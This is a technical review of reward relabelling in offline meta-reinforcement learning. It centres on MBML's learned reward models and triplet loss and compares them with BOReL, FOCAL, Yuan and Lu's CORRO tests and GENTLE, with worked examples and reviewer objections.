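BOReL's relabelling also leaves some correlation between behaviour and task, because half the episodes in each trajectory still come from the task's own training agent. With 80 tasks, an encoder that ignored rewards and guessed that the goal was wherever the agent went first would be right about half the time in training. *Disentangling Policy from Offline Task Representation Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* similarly says that other relabelling methods don't eliminate the correlation. Full policy replaying would remove this correlation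 when tasks differ only in their rewards, because it draws every episode's policy at random from the same set.

Relabelling can't add states that no agent visited or actions that no agent took. In Ant-Semi-circle, BOReL's average return was 171.8 when the training agents started at random positions, 102.8 when they started at random positions outside the semi-circle, and 99.2 when they all started at the same point. Adding conservative Q-learning, which guards against overestimating the value of actions missing from the data, raised the return from 99.2 to only 112.4.

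BOReL also outperformed an online version of PEARL and the offline method of Li, Vuong and colleagues. Much of that advantage probably comes from BOReL's planned exploration, since the other two methods use Thompson sampling. Comparing BOReL with and without relabelling gives better evidence for relabelling itself.

### Hindsight relabelling in online learning

Researchers also relabel experience while an agent is still collecting data, usually so that it learns from fewer episodes. *Hindsight Foresight Relabeling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Peng and Gangwani, 2021) gives the example of an agent that shoots a hockey puck and misses the net to the right. The shot would have scored in a net placed further to the right, so the agent can store it as a success at the task of scoring in that net. This idea comes from Hindsight Experience Replay, a method for agents that are given their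 goal.

*Hindsight Task Relabelling* (Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez, 2021) adapts hindsight relabelling to agents that must infer their task. Giving each failed attempt its own new goal doesn't work in that setting, because the encoder requires all the transitions in a context set to come from one task. The method therefore picks one new task for a whole batch of transitions and recomputes all their rewards for that task. The agent can then start learning before it has succeeded at a real training task.

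The encoder needs the East/North data to include northward runs that earn 0 in task E. Turning failures into successes wouldn't add them. It would take a northward run from task E and store it under task N with reward c, a combination the data already include.

Wan and colleagues' own method can keep such failures. It estimates how well the agent would do on each task after using a trajectory to infer that task, and favours the tasks with high estimates. They tested it in a square with a possible goal in each corner and a penalty area near the actual goal. One trajectory hovered over the penalty area for one corner. Its return was −58 on that corner's task and −20 on the other three, so a method that chose tasks by return would avoid that corner's task. But the agent can infer the goal's location from the penalty, and the new method's estimate was highest for that task, at about −757, compared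 with −931 or lower for the others.

Wan and colleagues found that relabelling made no difference in most of their dense-reward tests, but in sparse-reward tests even relabelling with randomly chosen tasks helped a lot. This resembles BOReL's results, but Wan and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of exploring when rewards are rare. Dorfman and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, that of inferring the task. They left relabelling out of their online experiments because an online agent can collect the missing data.

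Wan and colleagues were surprised that relabelling still helped somewhat when the tasks also differed in their dynamics. But their agent kept collecting transitions with correct next states, so this is weak evidence that relabelling across such tasks would help with a fixed dataset.

### Whether the reward functions are available

Dorfman and colleagues call the assumption of known rewards "mild". They argue that practitioners normally have the reward function because they use it to tell the agent what to do, and they say that all earlier work on learning across tasks made the same assumption. They also relied on it to build one of their datasets. The standard algorithm couldn't solve Ant-Semi-circle with sparse rewards, so they trained the data-collecting agents with a reward based on distance, then replaced all those rewards with sparse ones. Wan and colleagues also find the assumption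 reasonable for many robot tasks, since a signal for success or failure is easy to specify.

Yuan and Lu rule out relabelling with the true reward functions because, in their fully offline setting, the learner has only the stored datasets and can't look up the reward another task would have given. Pong and colleagues likewise assume that someone labels the data with rewards once, and point out that designing rewards can be difficult or expensive. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran BOReL without the true reward functions when they compared it with methods that don't have access to them.

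The disagreement comes from the difference between having a reward function and having only a list of rewards. In a simulator, the reward is a line of code, and computing it for another task takes almost no computation time. If people scored the recordings by hand, the dataset contains their scores but no formula for producing new ones. With 80 tasks and 1,000 scored transitions for each, scoring every transition under every task would take 6.4 million judgements instead of 80,000.

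Researchers are most likely to know the true reward functions in simulation, where new data is also easy to collect. They are least likely to know them for records from hospitals or physical robots, which are a main reason for learning offline. Without the functions, researchers have to relabel by estimating the missing rewards from those in the data.

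## Relabelling with learned rewards and a triplet loss

MBML (Multi-task Batch RL with Metric Learning), introduced by Li and colleagues at NeurIPS 2020, relabels transitions without access to any task's reward function. For each task, it trains a reward model on that task's stored transitions and uses the model to predict the rewards that other tasks' transitions would receive under that task. It then trains the task encoder with a triplet loss, which can't reach zero if the encoder ignores rewards.

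### A policy and a reward model for each task

MBML first trains a separate policy on each task's dataset with Batch-Constrained Q-learning (BCQ), an offline algorithm that keeps its policy close to the actions in the data. BCQ trains three networks. For a given state, a generator G produces several candidate actions like those in the dataset, a perturbation network ξ makes a small correction to each, and a value function Q estimates the return of each corrected action. The policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Another offline algorithm could replace BCQ.

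Each task i also gets a reward model R̂ᵢ, a small network that takes a state and an action and outputs a predicted reward. Training minimizes the squared error (R̂ᵢ(s, a) − r)² over task i's own transitions. To relabel a context set Cⱼ from task j for task i, MBML keeps the states, actions and next states and replaces every reward with the prediction of task i's model:

Cⱼ→ᵢ = { (s, a, R̂ᵢ(s, a), s′) for each (s, a, r, s′) in Cⱼ }

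In the experiments, each task had 20 reward models, and MBML dropped transitions on which their predictions differed too much. If the tasks differ in their physics, the stored next states are wrong as well, so Li and colleagues also train models that predict the next state.

In the East/North example, relabelling a context set from N for task E means applying E's reward model to northward movement. E's data contain no northward movement, but suppose for now that the model correctly predicts 0. The relabelled set, C_N→E, then contains the velocity (0, c) with reward 0, while the original set, C_N, contains the same velocity with reward c.

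### The triplet loss

Metric learning trains networks to place similar inputs close together and different ones far apart. Its triplet loss compares one example with two references. In MBML the example is the relabelled set Cⱼ→ᵢ. The loss pulls its posterior towards that of Cᵢ, an ordinary context set from task i, because both sets have task i's rewards. It pushes the posterior away from that of Cⱼ, the set from which the relabelled transitions came. For task i, with K training tasks in all, the loss is

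Lᵢ = 1/(K − 1) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ max(0, d(q(Cⱼ→ᵢ), q(Cᵢ)) − d(q(Cⱼ→ᵢ), q(Cⱼ)) + m),

where q(C) is the encoder's posterior for the context set C, d is the KL divergence and m is the margin, which Li and colleagues set to 2. The loss is zero once the relabelled set is closer to Cᵢ than to Cⱼ by at least the margin. The full triplet loss averages Lᵢ over all the training tasks.

In the East/North example, suppose z is a single number and every posterior has variance 1, so the KL divergence is half the squared distance between the means. Suppose also that the encoder gives a posterior mean of 3 for E's context set and 0 for N's.

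| Encoder | Mean for C_N→E | Divergence from E's set | Divergence from N's set | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 − 0 + 2 = 6.5 |
| Uses rewards | 2.9 | 0.005 | 4.205 | 0 |

The encoder that ignores rewards has to put the relabelled set at 0, because that set has the same states and actions as N's set. The encoder that uses rewards can put it near E's set, which makes the sum inside the maximum about −2.2 and the loss zero.

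If the relabelled set's mean is x, the loss is 6.5 − 3x until it falls to zero at x ≈ 2.17. Beyond that point the triplet loss no longer moves the set, so the set doesn't have to land exactly on E's.

Only an encoder that combines velocity and reward can reach zero loss. The encoder that ignores rewards always gives Cⱼ and Cⱼ→ᵢ the same posterior, so the second divergence is always 0 and the loss is at least m. Moving E and N to the same point would cut its loss from 6.5 to 2, but no lower. An encoder that looked only at rewards would also have a loss of 2. The rewards in E's set and N's set are all c, so it would have to put both sets at the same point, and the two divergences would cancel.

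This holds no matter how little the original datasets overlap. When relabelled transitions are mixed into a task's data, an encoder may still be able to identify the task from the most common behaviour. The triplet loss prevents this because it compares two sets with identical behaviour.

Li and colleagues tried margins of 0, 2, 4 and 8 and found that performance hardly changed. One likely reason is that the encoder can satisfy a larger margin without learning anything new, by moving the means further apart or making the posteriors narrower. At variance 1/64, the same distance between means gives 64 times the divergence it gives at variance 1. Even with a margin of 0, the encoder in the example that ignores rewards would have a loss of 4.5.

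### Distilling the policies into one

The last stage is distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the outputs of several. Alongside the shared value function Q_D, MBML trains a shared generator G_D and a shared perturbation network ξ_D to match the separate ones. All three take z as an extra input. At each training step, MBML does the following:

1. It samples a context set of 64 transitions from every task.
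2. It relabels each task's set for every other task.
3. It computes the triplet loss from the original and relabelled sets.
4. For each task, it infers z from the task's own 64 transitions together with 64 transitions relabelled for that task.
5. It computes how far the shared networks, given that z, are from the task's own networks.
6. It adds the triplet loss and the three distillation losses with equal weight and updates all the shared networks and the encoder.

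The encoder learns only from the triplet loss and the value function's distillation loss. Li and colleagues block gradients to it from the generator and the perturbation network.

The 64 relabelled transitions for a task come from all the other tasks. With ten training tasks, about seven come from each of the other nine, and the triplet loss compares groups of about that size. MBML matches the sizes of the three groups in each comparison. A PEARL-style encoder's posterior narrows with every transition, so the posteriors for two groups of different sizes could have a large divergence even if their means were the same.

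The relabelled transitions train only the encoder. The separate BCQ policies and the shared networks learn from the original data, although the shared networks also receive a z that the encoder inferred partly from relabelled transitions. A wrong predicted reward can therefore cause the encoder to infer the wrong task, but it is never used as a target for a value function. Li and colleagues note that the BCQ policies could in theory learn from relabelled data too, and say they left this out because they were studying task inference.

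### Results on six task families

The experiments used six families of simulated tasks, each with 10 training tasks (30 in WalkerParam) and 8 unseen test tasks. The main baseline was Contextual BCQ, a single BCQ agent that takes z as an extra input and trains its encoder only through the value function's loss. Li and colleagues also ran PEARL on the stored data. MBML beat both by what they call a healthy margin in five of the six families. PEARL diverged on AntDir. Contextual BCQ trained stably in every family but converged to lower returns than MBML.

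The percentages in the table come from the author response to the NeurIPS reviews and refer to average return on the unseen tasks. The last column compares MBML with a version that has a triplet loss but no relabelled transitions.

| Task family | What differs between tasks | Gain over Contextual BCQ | Gain over the version without relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntDir (four-legged robot) | running direction | 25% | 20% |
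| AntGoal (four-legged robot) | place to reach | 26% | 26% |
| HumanoidDir-M (humanoid) | running direction | 28% | 14% |
| UmazeGoal-M (U-shaped maze) | place to reach | clear, no figure | clear, no figure |
| WalkerParam (two-legged walker) | physics | clear, no figure | none |
| HalfCheetahVel (two-legged runner) | target speed | no figure | none |

The percentages are hard to compare across families because they depend on where each reward scale has its zero. Returns on AntGoal are negative (the agents that generated the data averaged about −100), so a 26% gain presumably means the penalty shrank by about a quarter. On HumanoidDir-M, about 1,000 points of the return are a bonus for staying upright. If Contextual BCQ had scored 1,500, a 28% gain would bring the score to 1,920, but the return beyond that bonus would have risen by 84%. The percentages also compare only averages, with no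 indication of how much the results varied between runs.

### Removing relabelling or the triplet loss

MBML differs from Contextual BCQ in several ways, including distillation, so its better performance can't be attributed to relabelling alone. Li and colleagues therefore trained three reduced versions of MBML.

The version without relabelling applies a triplet loss to original context sets only. It samples ten sets per task and uses the hardest comparisons, which are the two sets from the same task with the most different posteriors and the two sets from different tasks with the most similar ones. This is a strong method in ordinary metric learning, but it does not correct the wrong dependency in the East/North example. An encoder that maps every eastward set to 3 and every northward set to 0 has a divergence of 0 within each task and 4.5 between tasks. With a margin of 2, its loss is zero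 even though it ignores rewards. The gains of 14% to 26% from adding relabelled transitions are consistent with this explanation. Relabelling also reduces the computation needed for the loss, because the number of comparisons no longer grows with the square of the number of sets per task.

The version without a triplet loss still gives the encoder relabelled transitions, but trains it only through the value function's distillation loss. It did worse than the full method on AntDir, AntGoal and HumanoidDir-M, and on AntGoal it overfitted to the training tasks. Two features of the set-up may explain why relabelled data weren't enough by themselves:

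- With ten tasks, half of the encoder's input comes from the task's own behaviour policy and only about a eighteenth from each of the others. An encoder can pick out the most common behaviour and ignore the rewards.
- The distillation loss may give the encoder little reason to identify the task at all. Q_D also takes the state and action as inputs, and where the datasets don't overlap, these already determine which value function it has to match.

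The last version has only distillation and an encoder, without relabelling or a triplet loss. The full method significantly outperformed all three versions on AntDir, AntGoal and HumanoidDir-M, and did at least as well as each of them in every other family.

### Where relabelling made no difference

On WalkerParam, the reduced versions scored about as well as the full method. In their reply to the reviewers, Li and colleagues agreed that the improvement over the baselines there comes from distillation. By their own timings, the full method took 21.4 hours on WalkerParam, compared with 6.4 hours for the version without relabelling.

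They suggest that WalkerParam and HalfCheetahVel don't benefit because these robots have fewer dimensions, so random behaviour makes the datasets of different tasks overlap more. The humanoid's state does have 376 numbers, but the ant is hardly more complex than the half-cheetah. *FOCAL* (Li, Yang and Luo, 2020) lists 27 numbers for the ant's state, 20 for the half-cheetah's and 17 for the walker's. The maze is simpler than any of them, since the agent is a ball moving in two dimensions, yet relabelling helped there.

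A better explanation seems to be how far apart the different tasks take their agents. Agents with goals in different corners of a maze end up in different places, and so do ants running in different directions. But a half-cheetah that has to run fast passes through the lower speeds on its way, so the datasets for different target speeds share many transitions. Dorfman and colleagues also found that relabelling had little effect on this family. In WalkerParam the tasks differ in their physics. Yuan and Lu's tests on such families showed only small losses when the context came from another task's policy, so relabelling may have had little to correct.

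However, the HalfCheetahVel result doesn't prove that the encoders used rewards correctly, because MBML's agents collected their own contexts, which is an easier test than Yuan and Lu's.

### Further training on a new task

If the agent can also keep learning on the new task, the stored data can give it a head start. Li and colleagues use the multi-task policy to collect 10,000 transitions on the new task, then train a new policy to imitate the multi-task policy's actions. The encoder infers z from the same transitions, and Q_D with z fixed at that value initializes the new value function. Training then continues with soft actor-critic (SAC), the online algorithm that also generated the stored datasets.

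On HumanoidDir-M, the agent needed 85,000 further interactions to converge, 76% fewer than the 350,000 needed by an agent trained from scratch. On AntGoal, it needed 100,000, compared with 350,000 from scratch. It converged significantly faster in five of the six families. Li and colleagues had modified SAC to keep training stable, so they also tested an agent trained from scratch with the same modifications. Their agent still converged faster.

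These savings show that data from old tasks can speed up learning on a new one, but they provide little evidence about the effect of relabelling. The agents trained from scratch had no stored data, whereas the initialized agent on AntGoal used 300,000 transitions from each of ten tasks. A comparison with an agent initialized from the version without relabelling would have isolated the effect of relabelling.

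### The reviewers' objections

The sharpest criticism of Li and colleagues' paper came from the fourth NeurIPS reviewer, who counted significant improvements on only two of the six families, HumanoidDir and WalkerParam. The list of families was slightly different then, because the maze was added after the reviews. The reviewer discounted HumanoidDir because Li and colleagues had changed its reward but still reported it under the original name, and WalkerParam because the reduced versions did just as well. That left no family in which relabelling and the triplet loss had clearly helped. The reviewer also doubted that the learned rewards would be accurate enough on other tasks' data.

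Li and colleagues responded with the percentages in the table and the new results on the maze. They accepted the point about WalkerParam, renamed the altered benchmark HumanoidDir-M and promised results for both versions. The reviewer raised the paper's score but still opposed accepting it, mainly because the presentation needed a lot more work.

The reply only partly answers the objection about effect size. AntDir and AntGoal are unaltered benchmarks, and gains of 20% and 26% from relabelling are not trivial. But the reviewer had said that the differences between the full and reduced versions didn't look significant, and averages without a measure of spread can't show whether they are.

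Another reviewer saw clear improvements on five of the six families but called the baselines "somewhat poor" and thought Contextual BCQ was more like a reduced version of MBML than a real competitor. This reviewer suggested MetaGenRL, a newer method for online learning. When Li and colleagues ran it on stored data, its performance collapsed even on a training task, so it didn't provide a stronger comparison. The meta-reviewer, summarizing the case for acceptance, described the work as "a bag of good tricks" and again asked for better baselines.

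### Later comparisons

MBML's scores date from 2020, and FOCAL appeared the same year. Li, Yang and Luo ran MBML's official code on their own datasets and found that FOCAL did better in almost every family they tested. They also object that MBML needs a BCQ policy and a reward model for every training task, while FOCAL trains one encoder and one policy together. In a navigation task with sparse rewards, MBML's return stayed at zero, but they left that result out of their main comparison because they couldn't rule out a mistake in the implementation.

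This comparison doesn't test how well either method avoids the wrong dependency. The test contexts came from stored datasets of the same quality as the training data, so an encoder could do well by recognizing the behaviour policy. For several families, Li, Yang and Luo also chose training data from all stages of the agents' learning, which overlaps more between tasks than expert data does. When they trained FOCAL on expert data in the sparse navigation task and gave it contexts from random behaviour, its return fell from 8.16 to 4.43.

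More recent work has largely stopped comparing against MBML. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with FOCAL and several of FOCAL's successors, but not with MBML. Jeong and colleagues train their encoder with FOCAL's loss and a penalty on the information that z contains about states and actions, without a separate policy or reward model for each task.

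## When the learned reward is wrong on another task's data

MBML trains each reward model on one task's transitions, then uses it to relabel transitions from other tasks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes a model of one task's reward generalizes to the other tasks' state-action pairs, even if the datasets barely overlap. In the East/North example, E's model was trained only on eastward movement and has to predict the reward for going north. So far the example has relied on the model correctly predicting 0.

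### The circularity objection

The fourth NeurIPS reviewer of Li and colleagues' paper considered this the method's main weakness. The lack of overlap that misleads the encoder also leaves each reward model without data on the movements it has to label. Li and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated networks could make task inference more accurate. The reviewer asked why one wouldn't then use such networks for the policy directly.

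They replied that a reward function is much simpler than the function the encoder has to learn. For the humanoid, the encoder takes in 98,560 numbers (128 transitions of 770 numbers each) and outputs a distribution over 20 numbers, while the reward model takes in fewer than 400 numbers and outputs one. They added that model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns a model of its environment, already depends on reward models that generalize.

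A simpler function usually needs less data, but several simple functions can fit the same data and give different values elsewhere. Learned models in offline model-based methods may also generalize poorly, so some of these methods add conservative penalties during training. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) cites several.

Li and colleagues also point out that each reward model learns from a single task, so it doesn't have to infer the task. This rules out the wrong dependency in the reward model, because a model trained to predict rewards can't ignore them. But the models are trained separately, so E's model still has no data on northward movement.

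Their best reply is that the reward models only need to label enough pairs correctly that the encoder has to use the rewards. A few correct labels can strongly affect the output of a PEARL-style encoder, which can give some transitions much more weight than others. Suppose E's model labels 64 northward transitions, correctly giving four a reward of 0 and wrongly giving the rest a reward of c. If the encoder assigns a mean of 3 and a variance of 0.01 to the four, and a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 to the other 60, the combined mean is about 2.6, which is close to E's mean of 3 even though 94% of the labels are wrong.

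A reward model is usually most accurate near the data it was trained on. Where another task's data overlaps with that data, the encoder already has examples of similar movements with different rewards. The encoder most needs relabelled examples where the datasets don't overlap, which is also where the reward model is least reliable.

The reviewer found the argument about "enough pairs" valid but wanted a test of it, for example by mixing true rewards with random ones. The published paper doesn't include such a test. Mixing in random rewards would show how many correct labels are enough when the errors are random, but a reward model's errors can also be systematic. If E's model is wrong about going north, it may be wrong in the same way for every northward transition.

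### Two reward functions that fit the same data

E's dataset contains only the velocity (c, 0), always with reward c. "Reward is eastward velocity" and "reward is speed" both fit this data perfectly, but for northward movement at speed c, the first predicts a reward of 0 and the second predicts c.

If E's model learns that reward is speed, it relabels N's transitions with reward c, which they already had. The relabelled set C_N→E is then identical to N's original set C_N. The triplet loss is still meant to separate the two sets' posteriors, but an encoder gives identical inputs the same posterior. The divergence between them is therefore always 0, and the loss is the divergence between N's posterior and E's posterior, plus the margin.

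With the posteriors and margin from the earlier triplet-loss example, the loss is 6.5 even for an encoder that would use rewards correctly. Only moving E and N closer together lowers the loss, which reaches its minimum of 2 when the encoder gives both tasks the same posterior. Training now pushes the encoder to merge the tasks it is supposed to tell apart.

MBML's other losses may not do much to stop this. The shared value function may not need z where the datasets don't overlap, but the shared action generator needs it at the starting position, where one task's policy goes east and the other's goes north. If z is the same for both tasks, minimizing the squared error gives the average of the two velocities, (c/2, c/2). An agent moving at this velocity would earn half the available reward in either task.

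Real datasets are more varied than this, but they may still not show which reward function is correct. Suppose an agent moving east at speed c also drifts north at 0.1c. Its total speed is about 1.005c, so the two reward functions differ by only 0.5% on that transition, although they differ by c for an agent moving due north at speed c. A reward model could therefore learn the wrong function with almost no training error.

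Relabelling with the true reward function adds information, because the function specifies the reward for going north in task E. A learned reward adds no observations, since it depends only on E's stored data and on how the network extrapolates from it. However, the encoder is trained on the relabelled transition in the same way as on any other example.

Relabelling can therefore also create a difference that doesn't exist. Both original datasets could have come from a single task that rewards speed. If E's model then predicted 0 for going north, the encoder would learn to separate two identical tasks. The MDP ambiguity would remain, because the separation would be based on the reward model's assumption rather than on evidence in the data.

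### Wrong predictions that still separate the tasks

E's model could also predict a reward other than 0 or c. The table shows what the encoder might learn from four possible predictions, and what it would probably infer when an agent in task E really goes north and receives 0.

| Predicted reward for going north in E | Can the encoder tell the relabelled set from N's? | Likely inference from a real reward of 0 |
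|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | E |
| c/2 | yes | E, since 0 is even further from N's reward of c |
| c | no | no reliable answer |
| 2c | yes | N, since the encoder has learned that E's reward is above c |

In the last row, the triplet loss can fall to zero and the encoder does use rewards, but it has learned to use them the wrong way round. Forcing the encoder to use rewards, as in the "enough pairs" argument, is therefore not sufficient if the predicted rewards are on the wrong side of the stored ones.

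This could easily happen when the task is to run at a given speed. Ignoring the small penalty for effort, the reward at speed v is −|v − 1| if the target speed is 1. An agent that accelerates from rest to the target sees its reward rise from −1 to 0, which also fits the straight line v − 1. Now suppose the model relabels data from an agent running at speed 2. The correct reward is −1, but the straight line gives +1, which is higher than any reward in this task family. (If the agent sometimes overshot its target while learning, its data would help to correct this.)

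A straight line works much better when the task is to run in a given direction, because the reward is proportional to the velocity in that direction. How well a reward model generalizes therefore depends on both the shape of the reward function and the overlap between datasets.

### Dense, sparse and image-based rewards

Li and colleagues tested MBML only on tasks with relatively dense rewards. Even a narrow dataset from such a task contains some information about how the reward changes. If the reward is sparse, the model has to learn where it begins and ends from the few transitions near the goal.

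Yu and colleagues used learned rewards to label extra data, mostly in tasks with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In one test, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal in a medium-sized maze. The agent had 10,000 expert transitions with rewards and a larger dataset without them. Training only on the expert transitions gave a score of 17.2. Adding the larger dataset raised the score to 83.1 when it was labelled with the true rewards, but lowered it to 0 when it was labelled with predicted ones.

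They also shared data between tasks. With three goals in the medium maze, the average success rate was 21.6% without sharing, 22.9% with sharing and true rewards, and 3.8% with sharing and predicted rewards. On four tasks in which a robot arm opened or closed a door or a drawer, success with predicted rewards ranged from 0% for opening the door to 99.3% for closing it. True rewards gave 48.3% for closing the door, so the success rate is at best a rough measure of how accurate the predicted rewards were.

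Dense rewards didn't guarantee good predictions either. For a hopping robot with 10,000 expert transitions and a million random ones, the score was 86.1 with true rewards and 67.6 with predicted rewards, compared with 77.1 when training on the expert transitions alone.

These agents learned their policies from the relabelled data, while MBML uses it only to train the encoder. Yu and colleagues suggest that predicted rewards are particularly harmful in policy training because it favours actions whose rewards the model overestimates. An encoder doesn't choose actions, so this problem doesn't arise. Their results are stronger evidence that reward models can be wrong on unfamiliar data than that these errors would harm an encoder's training.

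Neither paper tests reward models on images. MBML's inputs are measurements of the robot's own body, such as joint positions and velocities. With camera images, a reward model would also have to learn which parts of the picture matter. Yu and colleagues ran experiments with images but left out the reward models, because in the earlier tests these had generally done no better than training without shared data.

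### MBML's tests of its reward models

Li and colleagues measured a reward model's error on state-action pairs from another task and found that it was low for both a single model and an ensemble. This is direct evidence for their assumption, but the error also has to be small compared with the difference between the tasks' rewards. If two tasks have target speeds 0.2 apart, their rewards for the same movement differ by at most 0.2, so an error of that size can erase the difference.

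A version of MBML trained with the true reward functions did only slightly better than the version with learned rewards on UmazeGoal-M, the family of tasks in a U-shaped maze. This comparison is the more useful test because it measures the agent's performance, and it supports the claim that the reward models only have to be good enough.

But the maze is a favourable case. The agent is a simple ball that always starts in the middle of the U, and the goals are near the two corners, so agents with goals at the same corner take similar routes. There is no such comparison for AntDir, AntGoal or HumanoidDir-M, where the robots are much more complex.

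Those families are also easier than East/North in one respect, because the reward models often had to extrapolate across much less than the 90° between east and north. Li and colleagues drew the directions and goals from a 120° arc, so two random directions differ by 40° on average.

### Yuan and Lu's comparison

Yuan and Lu found that learned relabelling could make task inference much worse. They tested it as one way of training the encoder in CORRO, their own method, which learns from individual transitions. The encoder sees one transition and has to pick out another from the same task among 16 negative examples. Ideally, a negative example has the same state and action as the original transition but the reward and next state of a different task. They compared four sources of negative examples:

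- **Generative model:** one model, trained on all the tasks' data together, generates a reward and next state for the original state and action.
- **Random rewards:** random noise changes the original reward.
- **Relabelling:** separate models for each task predict the reward and next state that another task would give.
- **No generated examples:** the negatives are real transitions from other tasks, usually with different states and actions.

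The table gives the average returns with ordinary and out-of-distribution contexts. The training loss is lower when the encoder is better at picking out the matching transition.

| Task family | Source of negatives | Training loss | Ordinary contexts | Out-of-distribution contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah-Vel | Generative model | 0.07 | −33.7 | −89.7 |
| | Random rewards | 0.83 | −34.3 | −84.5 |
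| | Relabelling | 0.04 | −40.8 | −245.3 |
| | None generated | 1.20 | −34.1 | −97.6 |
| Point-Robot | Generative model | 2.83 | −9.41 | −9.42 |
| | Random rewards | 0.54 | −5.19 | −6.39 |
| | Relabelling | 0.04 | −9.22 | −9.27 |
| | None generated | 1.46 | −5.24 | −6.52 |

On Half-Cheetah-Vel with out-of-distribution contexts, relabelling did far worse than using no generated examples, and about as badly as Offline PEARL. On Point-Robot, it failed even with in-distribution contexts, judged against a random policy's score of about −9. These differences are much larger than the variation between the five random seeds. Yuan and Lu attribute the poor results to inaccurate predictions on unfamiliar data.

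The errors were probably not of the "reward is speed" kind, in which relabelling leaves the transitions unchanged. If they had been, the encoder could not have recognized the negative examples, but it recognized them easily, with a loss of 0.04.

The generative model failed in that way on Point-Robot. Choosing at random among 17 transitions gives a loss of ln 17, or about 2.83, which is the loss in the table. Yuan and Lu explain that the datasets there don't overlap, so the model reproduced the outcome from the one task in which each state-action pair occurred. The negative examples were then nearly identical to the original transitions, and the agent did no better than a random policy.

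With relabelling, the negative examples may have been too easy to recognize, for example because a predicted next state didn't follow from the action. An encoder could then get a low loss by giving all real transitions one representation and all generated transitions another. At test time every transition is real, so z would be the same for every task. This would explain why relabelling scored about −9.2 on Point-Robot with either kind of context. It doesn't explain why the agent did reasonably well on Half-Cheetah-Vel with ordinary contexts. There the encoder must have distinguished the tasks, perhaps by recognizing the behaviour policies.

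### Why the two studies may disagree

Yuan and Lu's relabelling replaces the next states as well as the rewards, even though the tasks in both families differ only in their rewards. The stored next states were already correct, so replacing them could only add errors. MBML keeps them in such families. MBML also drops transitions on which its reward models' predictions differ too much, while Yuan and Lu describe no such filter.

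In Yuan and Lu's test, relabelled transitions serve only as negative examples, so the encoder can succeed by separating real transitions from generated ones. But MBML's triplet loss also pulls each relabelled set towards a real set from the task whose rewards it has. If an encoder put all real sets at one point and all relabelled sets at another, the two divergences that the loss compares would be equal, and the loss would stay equal to the margin.

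The amount of data doesn't explain the poor result on Half-Cheetah-Vel. Yuan and Lu had 200,000 transitions per task there, compared with 60,000 in MBML's version. On Point-Robot they had only 2,100, which may have made the reward models less accurate.

Finally, MBML's agents collected their own contexts, which is an easier test than the one that produced the −245.3. Yuan and Lu's comparison therefore does not test MBML directly, but it shows that relabelling with a separate model for each task can be worse than not relabelling.

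### A later test with expert data

*Generalizable Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Data Limitations* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested relabelling on data that should be harder for reward models. The behaviour policies were all experts, so the datasets lacked the varied behaviour that MBML's agents recorded early in learning. The paper's method, GENTLE, trains a model of the reward and next state for each task and uses it to label states from other tasks' data. GENTLE trains the encoder to help a second network predict these rewards and next states, without a triplet loss.

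The full method also replaces the stored actions with actions from the current policy. A reduced version keeps the stored actions, which makes it closer to MBML. The table compares the reduced version with one that uses no relabelling. The agents collected their own contexts, and each result is an average over eight random seeds.

| Task family | Training tasks, without → with relabelling | Unseen tasks, without → with relabelling |
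|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-Dir (run forwards or backwards) | 91 → 1,512 | no unseen tasks |
| Ant-Dir (run in a direction) | 207 → 438 | 126 → 356 |
| Cheetah-Vel (hold a speed) | −368 → −304 | −440 → −448 |
| Point-Robot (reach a spot) | −12.8 → −16.9 | −15.5 → −17.7 |
| Hopper-Params (varying physics) | 165 → 200 | 144 → 189 |
| Walker-Params (varying physics) | 329 → 336 | 279 → 292 |

Cheetah-Dir is the closest of these to East/North, since it has only two tasks and the experts run in opposite directions. "Reward is velocity" and "reward is speed" both fit the data from an agent that only runs forwards. Relabelling still improved results greatly, which suggests that the models' predictions for the opposite direction were good enough. Without relabelling, results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 727.

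Like Yuan and Lu's version, GENTLE's relabelling procedure predicts next states and has no uncertainty filter. Relabelling still helped in some of GENTLE's tests, so those two features can't be enough by themselves to make it fail. The task family seems to matter a lot. GENTLE's reduced version did slightly worse with relabelling on Point-Robot and gained nothing on unseen tasks in Cheetah-Vel, the two kinds of task on which Yuan and Lu found that relabelling failed. MBML also gained nothing from relabelling on HalfCheetahVel. The large gains in GENTLE's tests came where the task was to run in a given direction.

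The shape of the reward may explain this pattern. A model that extrapolates linearly will be roughly right about running in a new direction but can be badly wrong about speeds beyond its target. It could make the same mistake about places beyond a goal. In Point-Robot, the goals are scattered over a square, so one goal can lie behind another. In AntGoal, where MBML did benefit from relabelling, the goals lie on an arc, so no goal is directly behind another as seen from the centre.

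Zhou and colleagues also varied how much of the encoder's relabelled data came from other tasks. On Ant-Dir, using only states from the task's own dataset gave the worst results. Adding states from other tasks helped at first, but at ratios of 12 or 15 to one, training became unstable and returns fell. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to errors in the learned models and settled on a ratio of three to one. The highest ratios also required using fewer of the task's own states, which may have contributed to the drop.

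## Ensembles as a check on learned rewards

MBML has no true rewards for the transitions it relabels, so it can't measure how wrong its predictions are. It trains an ensemble of several separate reward models for each task and drops the transitions on which their predictions differ too much. Li and colleagues use the spread of these predictions to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

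Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more data would reduce it. Task E's reward for going north is uncertain in this sense because E's dataset contains only eastward movement. One northward transition labelled with its reward would remove that uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcomes. If a faulty sensor added noise to E's rewards, going east at speed c might earn 0.9c on one step and 1.1c on the next. More data would give a better estimate of the average, but the next reward would remain unpredictable.

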